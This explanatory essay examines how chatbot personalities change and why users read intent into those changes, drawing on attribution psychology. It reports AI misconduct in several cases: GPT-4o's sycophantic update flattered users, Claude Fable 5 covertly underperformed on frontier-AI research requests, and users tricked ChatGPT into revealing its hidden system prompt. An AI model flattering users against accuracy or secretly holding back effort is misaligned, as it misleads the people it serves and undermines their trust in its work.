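# How users read intent into changes in an AI model's personality, and what follows

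## How a chatbot's personality comes to change

Companies revise their chatbots many times a year, and a revision can alter how a chatbot talks as well as what it can do. A model is the software that composes a chatbot's answers. Its *personality* is the consistent way it answers, including how warm, long, flattering and blunt its answers are, and how readily it refuses or disagrees. Even subtle changes of tone can set off a backlash, as Axios noted in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), and many of the people who complain assume the change was deliberate.

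A hypothetical user talks to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, most evenings through August 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launches a new version, Claude Fable 5.1. That evening, the user asks a typical question and gets four dry sentences instead of the usual friendly page. The user thinks Anthropic did this on purpose to save money. Psychologists call such an explanation an *attribution*, a person's account of why something happened, including who caused it and whether they meant to.

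That thought contains three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the chatbot's manner changed. Saved answers can settle this, as can putting the same question several times to the old and new versions. The second is that someone chose the change. Old answers are little help here, because they don't show what people at the company decided. The third is that they chose it for a particular reason. This is usually the hardest to check, because a decision can have several reasons and a company may publish only the presentable ones.

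In the imagined case, an outsider can learn more than usual about why the replies changed, because Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives Claude. The software developer Simon Willison compared the new set with the old in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). He reported an added instruction to keep replies focused and brief, and to give a high-level summary when someone asks for an explanation, unless they want depth. Anthropic did ask for brevity, then, and the purpose given in its *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) is to avoid overwhelming the reader. Shorter answers also cost less to generate, but the prompt doesn't show whether that played a part. It also asks for a warm tone, so if the user found the replies colder, the instructions had not called for that. Anthropic also changed the model that day, so the new instruction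 may account for only some of the shortening. A developer could test this by running the new model with and without the instruction.

### What sets a model's manner

Most of a chatbot's personality comes from *post-training*. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, but it has no settled way of behaving in conversation until post-training supplies one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on a broad set of good answers, some written by people and some by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for its models (the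 Model Spec) and whether users like the answers. Someone decides how much each signal counts, and the mix shapes how the model behaves.

After such an update, the chatbot's manner changes in every conversation at once, sometimes with a line or two of explanation from the company. The company may not be able to explain much more. In its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but acknowledged that it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed. People outside the company who have kept old answers can show that something changed, but they can only guess at the cause because they cannot see the reward signals.

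The *system prompt* is much quicker to change. It consists of instructions that the company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and rewriting it takes no retraining. OpenAI made its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational this way on 22 January 2026. To the user, a new system prompt can look like a new model. Some prompts also contain conditional instructions, so a chatbot's manner can vary with the conversation even without an update. Claude's September prompt, for instance, recommends shorter replies when a conversation feels risky, and Anthropic sometimes appends reminders to a user's message when an automatic check is triggered or a chat runs long.

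Outsiders can inspect system prompts more fully than anything else on this list, but not completely. Willison keeps a public archive where anyone can compare Anthropic's versions line by line. But when he asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned, the model produced a set of rules for it. According to its answer, these came from extra blocks of text that depend on which features are switched on, and Anthropic does not publish those with the core prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's prompt at all, so people who wanted to see it had to trick the model into repeating it.

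Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, also have a setting for how long they may think. Less thinking gives a faster but sometimes less thorough answer, which a user can easily read as laziness or indifference. OpenAI sometimes adjusts its defaults after experiments on the balance between speed and quality. Users can time the replies, but they can't tell from the timing alone whether a faster reply came from a lower setting, less busy servers or an easier question.

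A chatbot's personality can also change because a different model is answering. Software called a *router* can choose the model for each message. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 System Card*, the router introduced with GPT-5 in 2025 chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI continuously trains it on data that includes when users switch models by hand. People who reach their usage limit get a smaller "mini" model. OpenAI also began routing conversations with signs of acute distress to other models, a practice that some users came to dispute. When the company retires a model, old chats continue with its successor. For example, anyone who reopened a GPT-5.1 conversation after 11 March 2026 got replies from a different model.

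The user sees a change of voice in mid-conversation, with or without a label. ChatGPT will name the active model if asked, and Anthropic shows a notice when its safety checks hand a request from Fable to one of its Opus models. Without a label, the switch is hard to detect. When GPT-5 came out, an outside expert who spoke to Fortune (2025) could not rule out that GPT-4 had already used routing unannounced. Testers who run a whole benchmark can detect a switch more easily than a single user can. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, but Opus 4.8 scored 15.8 percent when run by itself, so a good part of the gap probably comes from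 the switch.

Memory also works by adding text. The software saves notes from earlier chats, or retrieves passages from them, and gives them to the model along with the new question. A user who once asked for blunt criticism of a cover letter might get a blunt response to a birthday poem weeks later. Anthropic has memory on by default for individual plans, according to its *Release notes* for August 2026, and lets people read and edit what the memory contains. Neowin reported that OpenAI added a display of some of the memories and past chats used for an answer. Here the user can find out more than any expert, because nobody else can reproduce the effect without the same history. Switching memory off and asking again is a fair first test of whether memory caused the change.

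The last cause is chance. A model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and the software draws from them, so identical questions can get a chatty answer and then a dry one. Small differences in wording matter too. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, said in Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) that over-agreeable models can make this worse by answering the same person differently after a slight rephrasing. One answer from yesterday and one from today are therefore very weak evidence that the model has changed, though twenty of each would be decent evidence. Comparing answers with a friend is less useful than it seems, because companies test candidate versions on a small share of their users, so two people may be using different models on the same afternoon.

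### Intended changes, side effects and faults

In an *intended change*, someone wanted the new manner and worked to get it. Knowing which part of the system changed is not enough to tell whether anyone wanted the result. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a model the company had made warmer after users said that AI should be enjoyable to talk to. In March 2026, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3 Instant to stop ending answers with teasers like "you'll never believe".

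Companies do not always announce the changes they make deliberately. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, it had the model give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. The policy was in the system card, a long technical document that few users read. After an outcry in June, the company apologised and said it would visibly send flagged requests to another model from then on. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one could be narrower and ship sooner. A user who suspected in May or June that Claude was holding back on such work may have been right or may have been imagining it, and had no good way to tell from the chat.

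A *side effect* is a trait that people did not ask for, produced by a training signal or rule they chose for another purpose. A *fault* occurs when a setting or piece of software differs from what its makers intended, as happened in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in 2026.

One entry in OpenAI's release notes describes both an intended change and a mistake. On 10 January 2026, the company lowered the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light settings because it had found that users preferred faster responses. The update also lowered the Extended setting by mistake. OpenAI reduced Standard slightly further on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. In the twenty-five days before Extended was restored, a Standard user and an Extended user could both have noticed hastier answers, but only the Standard user would have been right to think the change was deliberate.

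Outsiders mostly rely on the company to say which kind of change occurred, and a company has an interest in calling an unpopular change an accident. This is a reason to prefer cases with more than one source.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case involves *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of what is accurate or warranted. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and by the weekend users were sharing examples of absurd praise. The company published two explanations. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, added an inside account that drew on interviews with more than forty current and former employees.

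The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the button data probably made the sycophancy worse. Memory also increased the flattery in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained the problem more simply, saying that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

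Before launch, a new version had to pass several kinds of test. This one did well in automated evaluations of things like mathematics, coding and chat quality. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this candidate, which staff called HH, stood out from a handful of rivals because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

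Experienced staff also talk to each candidate for a while and judge how it feels, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that this one felt slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times reporters that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. Perhaps both are true, if colleagues discussed the worry but it was never formally listed as an objection. The people in charge relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impression, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

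In its release note of 25 April, the company said subtle changes had made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users noticed a more obvious change. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which the chatbot warmly encouraged a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. The writer Tim Urban pasted in some chapters of a manuscript, and the response made him feel like Mark Twain. When somebody asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential.

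People explained the flattery in very different ways. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user rejected the company's explanation and called the flattery a strategy to keep people talking until they depend on the product and pay for it. Others in the thread had suspected that they were the cause, and one wrote after the announcement, "Ok, so it wasn't me". The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that OpenAI had been testing personalities side by side, and that the more flattering answer tends to win a single comparison but flattery becomes unbearable when it is everywhere.

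A fourth theory blamed the system prompt, the one possible cause that outsiders could read. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the text before and after OpenAI's first repair, and the old version contained an instruction to match the user's "vibe". An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had also posted that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, first presented the phrase as the cause, then added a correction because OpenAI had confirmed that it was not and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

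Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to tell the model to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. On Monday it began restoring a version of the model from late March, a process that took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late March version. OpenAI kept that version despite this because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

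The first of the three claims in "they did this on purpose" is certain here, since OpenAI confirmed the change. The second is only partly supported. People at OpenAI chose to reward what users liked and to launch a version that some of their own testers distrusted, but nothing in either account suggests that anyone set out to make ChatGPT flatter people. The Model Spec already included an instruction not to, and Goldman quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted. Piper's guess was close to the mechanism. The forum user's darker reading also had some support, because daily return rates were among the numbers that favoured HH, but the evidence does not show a plan to make people dependent.

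### The goblins

From late 2025, OpenAI's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and did so more with almost every release. It is harder to think of a motive for this than for flattery, which might increase sales. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to its source.

The first sign came after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked for it to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52 percent. The increases did not seem alarming, and the company did not return to them until March 2026, when GPT-5.4 launched and used such words much more often.

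This time the analysts found that mentions of "goblin" clustered in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", whose system prompt specified a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", a rate nearly eighty times that of all other responses. The portion of the prompt that OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures. The cause lay in post-training, where OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. When staff compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, the signal scored the creature versions higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked.

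That explained the goblins in Nerdy answers. It did not explain why people who had never chosen Nerdy were getting them too. Training records showed that as the words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the habit in one setting and the model carried it into others. A loop probably made this worse: the model wrote answers with goblins in them, some of those answers became training examples for later rounds, and the next model learned that goblins were normal. The examples for GPT-5.5 turned out to contain plenty, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

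People at OpenAI chose a playful style for a small group of users who had asked for it, but a verbal tic spread to all users. The company took about four months from its first measurements to trace the tic to that style, even with full access to the training data and reward signals. Users could not have traced it from their chats alone.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for Codex, its programming tool, the company added a line to the developer's instructions forbidding mention of the creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts that people outside the company spotted that line before OpenAI had explained it. They could see a deliberate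 ban on goblins, raccoons and pigeons, but not the accident that had led to it. OpenAI published its account on 29 April, along with a command that removes the ban.

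## Why people take a change of tone as intended

The user who got four dry sentences from Claude and suspected cost-cutting was reading intent into a change of tone, as people do with each other every day. When a friend turns cold, people want to know whether the friend means it, and they usually decide on little evidence. Psychologists have studied these judgments since the 1940s. Almost all of that research is about people judging other people, so applying it to a chatbot means extrapolating.

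### From an act to a motive

In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), the psychologist Fritz Heider distinguished *personal causality*, which covers what someone brings about on purpose, from *impersonal causality*, which covers everything else, including what people cause without meaning to. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, give the example of someone who is sad because of a thought about a dead brother. The sadness comes from the person but is unintended, so it counts as impersonal. The goblins in ChatGPT's answers also count as impersonal, because people at OpenAI caused them by rewarding a playful style, without anyone there trying to get goblins.

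Heider thought the distinction between intended and unintended behavior mattered because other people, unlike objects, "can benefit or harm us intentionally". A friend who is cold because of a headache will probably be friendly again tomorrow, but one who is cold on purpose may have a grievance worth finding out about.

He also described a clue that people use to infer intent. Someone with a goal who finds one route blocked will try another, so the result stays the same while the means vary. A falling rock does not adjust in this way. If the Claude user rephrases the question, adds detail, asks again and still gets four dry sentences, it can feel as if something is holding out against them. But an instruction to be brief would produce the same persistence whatever its purpose, and so could a training accident.

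Edward Jones and Keith Davis worked out the inference in more detail in *From Acts to Dispositions* (1965). In their account, someone who observes an act and its effects asks whether the person knew about those effects and could produce them, then works out which ones the person intended, and may infer a lasting trait. To find the intended effect, the observer compares the act with what the person could have done instead. Only effects unique to the chosen option help identify the intention, especially if there are few of them and most people would not want them.

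Suppose a company could have kept a friendly chatbot but released a curt one. Both answer questions. The curt one is less pleasant and cheaper to run, and since nobody supposes that the company wanted an unpleasant product, the saving looks like the point. A friendlier chatbot would reveal less, because nearly any company would like its product to be popular. If Jones and Davis are right, people should read more into a chatbot that turns cold than into one that turns warm. (The flattery of April 2025 attracted theories about motives too, but it was extreme enough that many users did not want it.)

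Inferring a purpose from a choice is sensible when there was a choice and the observer knows what the options were. The user doesn't know whether the company made a choice or what its options were. Shorter answers may also be easier to read, which would give the company a second possible purpose. If the change was an accident, there was no choice from which to infer a purpose.

Jones and Davis also expected people to draw stronger conclusions from an act that affects them, and even stronger ones from an act that seems aimed at them. They called this second factor *personalism*. A chatbot's change of tone can easily seem aimed at the user. An update may reach millions of people on the same day, but each of them sees the change in a reply to their own question, sometimes with details from an earlier conversation.

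In their theory, the observer concludes that someone has a trait, such as stinginess. Concluding that someone acted on purpose is different, although Malle (2003) points out in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations* that psychologists use the word "attribution" for both. A user can decide that a company is greedy without showing that greed, or any decision at all, caused a particular change in tone.

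### Kelley's three tests and the forum thread

Before asking about motives, the user has to work out what caused the change. Claude may be different, or the user may have worded the question badly. Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people identify the cause of an effect by looking at how the effect varies. Psychologists in that period pictured ordinary people as "intuitive scientists", according to Alicke and co-authors (2015).

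In the Claude case, the effect is getting curt answers. Kelley's *consistency* is whether the user gets them every time. *Distinctiveness* is whether the user gets them only from Claude or also from other chatbots. *Consensus* is whether other users also get them from Claude.

McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested the theory on 87 male undergraduates at Yale. They read short descriptions of events, such as "Ralph trips over Joan's feet while dancing", and said whether each was probably caused by the person, what the person was reacting to, the circumstances or a combination. Most of the students were also told whether other people tripped over Joan's feet, whether Ralph tripped over other partners' feet and whether he had tripped over hers before. A control group of 23 was told nothing more. The results below put the user in Ralph's place and Claude in Joan's.

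| Do other users get curt answers from Claude? | Do other chatbots answer this user curtly? | Does it keep happening? | What McArthur's students blamed in the matching pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The person (the user): 86 percent, against 24 percent with no information |
| Yes | No | Yes | The other party (Claude): 61 percent, against 18 percent |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The person, 45 percent, or both together, 35 percent |
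| Either | Either | No | The circumstances, more often than with no information |

On the first evening, the user has one short reply, which could have any cause. By the third evening the replies are still short, so chance is less likely, but the cause could still be either the user's wording or Claude. Then the user finds a forum thread where forty people are complaining about the same thing. If another chatbot still gives this user long, friendly answers, the case now matches the second row of the table, and the user blames the model or its maker instead of the prompt. The forum users who had blamed themselves for GPT-4o's flattery went through something similar, although OpenAI's announcement was by then better evidence than the thread.

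It is less clear how much a thread of complaints persuades people. Of McArthur's three kinds of information, consensus had the smallest effect on blaming the person. It accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in those judgements, compared with 22 percent for distinctiveness and 16 percent for consistency. It also made a significant difference only when distinctiveness supported the same conclusion. Going by these figures, forty complaints alone should persuade people less than forty complaints plus a quick comparison with another chatbot.

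But users may not frame the problem this way. Someone who sees Claude as the actor, and themselves as the one it is reacting to, will read the same thread as evidence that Claude is curt with everybody. In Kelley's scheme, that is information about distinctiveness, the more powerful kind. So people who already treat the chatbot as an agent might take such a thread more seriously. This is a guess based on the structure of the theory, since McArthur's students judged only people.

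McArthur gave the students their information, and noted that the study could not show whether people look for it unprompted. Forum users don't have to look for it, but the posts they see are a poor sample. People whose chatbot seems unchanged have little reason to start a thread about it. The same question can also get a long answer one day and a short one the next, so among many millions of users, some will always have just had a run of short answers. Forty complaints could therefore appear without any change to the model.

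Kelley thought that people who can't compare occasions or other users rely on what they already know about causes. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory in Psychology* gives the example of an athlete who fails a drug test. The athlete may have cheated, taken the substance by accident or been tricked by a coach, and any one of these would be enough to explain the result. A curt answer also has several sufficient causes, including a new instruction, less thinking time, a different model and chance. A user who has heard of only one of them will be too confident that it is the explanation.

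Even after working through all three tests, a user knows only that the cause lies with Claude, not whether anyone intended the change. Malle and Ickes trace this gap to a misreading of Heider. They argue that researchers from Kelley onwards replaced Heider's distinction between intentional and unintentional causes with one between the person and the situation, and so purpose dropped out of the theory. Textbook attribution theory is therefore better at explaining how users stop blaming themselves than why they start suspecting a plan.

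### What people require before they call an act intentional

Bertram Malle, one of the psychologists who put purpose back, studied what people mean when they say that someone did a thing intentionally. Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, reports the answer from experiments with the philosopher Joshua Knobe. People look for five things:

- a desire for an outcome
- a belief that the act will lead to it
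- an intention to perform the act
- the skill to perform it
- awareness of performing it.

Participants did not mention skill when they defined "intentionally", but they required it when they judged cases. They judged that someone who wanted a penny to land on heads, and got heads, had done so intentionally only if there was evidence that the person knew how to control a penny. Participants also agreed closely about which of twenty described acts were intentional, whether or not they were given a definition. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two preregistered replications, with 46 and 817 participants, that support this.

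Users probably judge skill worst of the five conditions. Training gives a company only partial control over a model's manner, and OpenAI needed about four months to find out where the goblins came from. But it is natural to assume that a company that can build ChatGPT can also decide how it talks, and therefore that any new manner is the one the company wanted.

Malle and Knobe also counted which behaviours people wonder about, using students' daily records of their thoughts and three twentieth-century novels. Of the behaviours people wondered about, 67 percent of other people's were intentional, while 73 percent of their own were unintentional. This makes sense because people mostly know why they did what they meant to do, while other people's choices affect them and need explaining.

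Malle argues that people wonder about something only if they notice it, can't explain it and care about the answer. A steady manner rarely meets those conditions, so few people who have always had friendly answers ask why they are friendly. A sudden change can quickly meet all three. Because people are used to wondering about others' intentional acts, they tend to ask "why did they do that?", which already assumes that somebody did it. Staff at the company, by contrast, know why they asked for shorter answers but are puzzled by the model's mentions of goblins, which they didn't ask for.

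People also explain intentional and unintentional acts differently. For an intentional act they usually give a *reason*, a belief or desire that led the person to decide on it. For an unintentional one they give a plain cause. In one of Malle's studies, a group of students rated how intentional twenty acts were, and a second group explained the same acts. The more intentional the first group rated an act, the more likely the second group was to explain it with reasons rather than causes, with a correlation of 0.93.

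Malle then reversed the procedure. He took two ambiguous acts, "Anne drove above the speed limit" and "Vince interrupted his mother", and gave people either a reason or a cause for each. People who read a reason thought the act was intentional, and people who read a cause thought it was not. If this carries over to companies, the explanations in a forum thread influence readers as well as the consensus. Someone with no opinion about whether a change was deliberate may come to believe that it was after reading "they shortened the answers to save money", because that post supplies a reason. A post blaming a botched update would have the opposite effect.

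Anyone who knows the culture can usually infer from an act what the person wanted, but the beliefs and alternatives that went into the decision may be known only to the person who made it. Users can guess that a company wanted to save money without any inside knowledge, but they would need it to guess that the company thought long answers were overwhelming people. This may be part of why users so readily suspect that a change was meant to increase sales or save money.

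An explanation can also be true without being anybody's reason. Knobe and Malle describe Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason is that he broke a window. Her tyrannical personality may also explain the punishment, but she does not think "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son". Similarly, pressure to cut costs might make a company more willing to tell its model to be brief, even if the people who wrote that instruction were thinking only about readers.

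### Harmful side effects

Knobe found in 2003 that people's judgements of intention also depend on whether the result is good or bad. He told people in a Manhattan park a story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment suffers. Eighty-two percent of the people who heard this story said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally.

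The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, and only the side effect differs. The resulting difference in people's judgments is now called the Knobe effect. It suggests that if an executive hears that a cheaper model will be colder, does not care, and approves it, most users would say the company made it colder intentionally. If the cheaper model were warmer instead, few would give the company credit for it.

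The chairman, however, knew what would happen. OpenAI seems not to have expected the goblins, and accounts differ on how clear the warning was before the GPT-4o update. The experiment doesn't show that people would call an unforeseen harm intentional. It may still explain some accusations about accidents, because users can't see what a company knew and may assume it knew what would happen.

Feltz, in *The Knobe Effect*, sorts the explanations into two groups. Some researchers think the ordinary concept of intentional action is itself partly moral. In that case, users who call a foreseen and harmful side effect intentional are using the word correctly. Others look for the cause outside the concept. For example, people may avoid saying "not intentionally" because it would seem to conflict with their wish to blame the chairman. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional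 Action*, suggest that people apply "intention" according to what they think was in someone's mind, but apply "intentionally" partly according to whether the act was bad. A survey could therefore get different answers from the same user to "Did the company intend to make the chatbot colder?" and "Did the company make it colder intentionally?"

### Treating the chatbot as someone

In the cases so far, users mostly attribute intent to the company, whose staff do have intentions. Users also describe the chatbot itself as bored, offended or fed up, and this needs a different explanation.

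The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a complicated thing will do. The *physical stance* means working from its materials and the laws of physics. The *design stance* means assuming it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks. The *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asking what such an agent would do next. Someone playing a chess computer cannot follow its circuits, but can predict many of its moves by assuming it wants to win. Dennett recommended the intentional stance wherever it predicts well.

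The intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, predicts a steady chatbot's behaviour fairly well and takes little effort. A user might say that Claude "likes" explaining things, and plan accordingly. When Claude's manner changes, a user who keeps to this stance has to revise the beliefs or desires they attributed to it, and concludes that Claude is annoyed or has lost interest. A user who takes the design stance, which explains behaviour by what a thing was made to do, concludes instead that its makers may now want it for a different purpose.

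When an alarm clock fails to ring, people stop thinking about its purpose and check the battery. Dennett thought that malfunctions generally force this shift to the physical stance, in which people explain a thing by its physical makeup. But a curt answer doesn't look like a malfunction. It is grammatical, relevant and possibly quite polite, so nothing in it prompts the user to look for a fault rather than a motive.

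In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human mental states or character to something that is not human. According to the theory, people do this more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit, when they badly want to understand or predict something, and when they want company.

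A change of tone should affect the second factor most. A predictable chatbot needs little explanation, but when it becomes erratic, explaining it in human terms helps people make sense of it. Waytz and colleagues tested this in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010). People whose computers gave them more trouble were more likely to say that the machine seemed to have beliefs and desires of its own. That could have other causes, but people also saw more of a mind in gadgets when the experimenters described them as unpredictable. So a person who has long treated a chatbot as software might start talking about its moods when its tone changes. The wish for company also matters, because a lonely person has more to lose when the chatbot turns cold and so has more reason to want an explanation.

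*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews an evolutionary account that suggests the same thing. It was safer for our ancestors to mistake a wind-blown bush for a predator than a predator for a bush, so people may have evolved to see agents too often. One version of the theory adds that they also see purpose too often in ambiguous events, and an unexplained change of tone is ambiguous. The account is plausible, but it is hard to test and would fit almost any amount of suspicion.

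Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford found that people apply social rules to computers without believing that computers are people. In an experiment from *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), students worked with a computer tutor and then rated it. They rated the tutor more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked, much as people are kinder about a lesson when talking to the teacher who gave it. Nass later argued that this was a habit triggered by cues such as language and turn-taking. This implies that users may feel snubbed when a chatbot's tone changes, even if they don't believe a program can be offended, but not that they will think the snub was deliberate.

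The best-known demonstration of how readily people see intentions is Heider and Simmel's 1944 study, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, in which people watched a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, all but one of the 34 viewers saw a social drama. Psychologists usually take this as proof that people project intentions onto anything that moves. Malle and Ickes, drawing on Heider's autobiography, suggest instead that the viewers recognized a story Heider had put in the film. He had planned the small triangle and the circle as lovers or friends and the big triangle as a bully.

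Users have fairly good reason to treat a chatbot's tone as intended. Companies train models to sound friendly and write instructions asking for a warm tone, so a user who finds Claude warm has noticed something that people intended. A change of tone is harder to interpret. If Claude turns cold, someone may have intended that too, or it may be an accident that resembles a tone a person would choose.

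The impression is harder to dismiss when it comes from language than when it comes from moving triangles. People attributed understanding even to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Freire and colleagues describe the view that the impression faded quickly with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. They call the general tendency *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. It may persist even when people know they are talking to a program.

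### What people answer when researchers ask

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States about whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and published the results in 2024. Sixty-seven percent allowed at least some possibility that it does, but that includes anyone who answered even slightly above the bottom of the scale. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more experience to it. The question was about experience, though, and somebody might think that a chatbot feels something without thinking that it chose to be curt.

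In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring perceived intent. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without a background in computing to one of four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Each video was based on one of Dennett's stances. The fourth group watched no video. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

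People rated models fairly high on cognitive capacities, at 4.60 on average, and low on emotional ones, at 1.75. The companion video raised these ratings to 5.00 and 2.15, compared with averages of 4.47 and 1.62 in the other groups. The machine and tool videos had no such effect. The companion video described models as having intentions, so some viewers may have repeated what they had heard, but the overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned.

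A second experiment, in August 2025, asked 604 people to rate only ten of the capacities. Five of these (free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness) had grouped together as "emotional", although they are closer to what most people would call having a mind of one's own. They averaged 2.19, about the same as nine months earlier, while ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22. The companion video again raised ratings.

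An average near 2 on a seven-point scale suggests that most users don't sincerely believe a chatbot has plans. The average combines intention with four other things, and it may hide a minority who are quite sure. Still, when people like the respondents see intent behind a change of tone, most of them are probably thinking of the company or speaking loosely about the chatbot. Those who regard the chatbot as a companion may be an exception, and how users distinguish the companion from the platform behind it is a separate question.

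Chen and colleagues measured beliefs about models in general, minutes after people watched a single video. They did not show anyone a chatbot whose manner had changed, so we can't tell from their experiments whether such a change raises the ratings, as the work on unpredictable gadgets suggests it would.

### Belief or manner of speaking

People say that the printer hates them or that the car doesn't want to start without meaning it literally. "Claude is in a mood today" may be the same sort of remark. If so, researchers who count such sentences as attributions of intent are counting a figure of speech. Grammar encourages the habit. Freire and colleagues point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb already makes ChatGPT a speaker, and that experts talk this way too.

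The objection that people are speaking figuratively is a good one for remarks about the chatbot, but much weaker for remarks about the company. "They made it colder to save money" is about people, who can want things and make decisions. The speaker may be exaggerating or joking, but the sentence has a literal meaning that is either true or false. Mixed sentences such as "ChatGPT doesn't want to help me any more because it's too expensive" are harder to interpret, because the first half may be idiom and the second half an accusation.

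The simplest way to find out whether people who say an AI model is in a mood mean it literally is to ask them. The low ratings in the experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that many would say they don't. But a direct question can make people more sceptical than they are during a conversation. Nass's students, if asked, would presumably have denied that they were being polite to a computer.

What people do is not decisive evidence either. People can be polite to a machine, or swear at it, out of habit. In the 2025 experiment, people also answered factual questions with the help of answers from a fictitious model. Those who had seen the companion video saw more of a mind in language models, but their answers agreed with the model's 77 percent of the time, about as often as everyone else's. More is at stake when somebody cancels a subscription because they think the company is cheating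 them, but they might have cancelled over the bad answers anyway.

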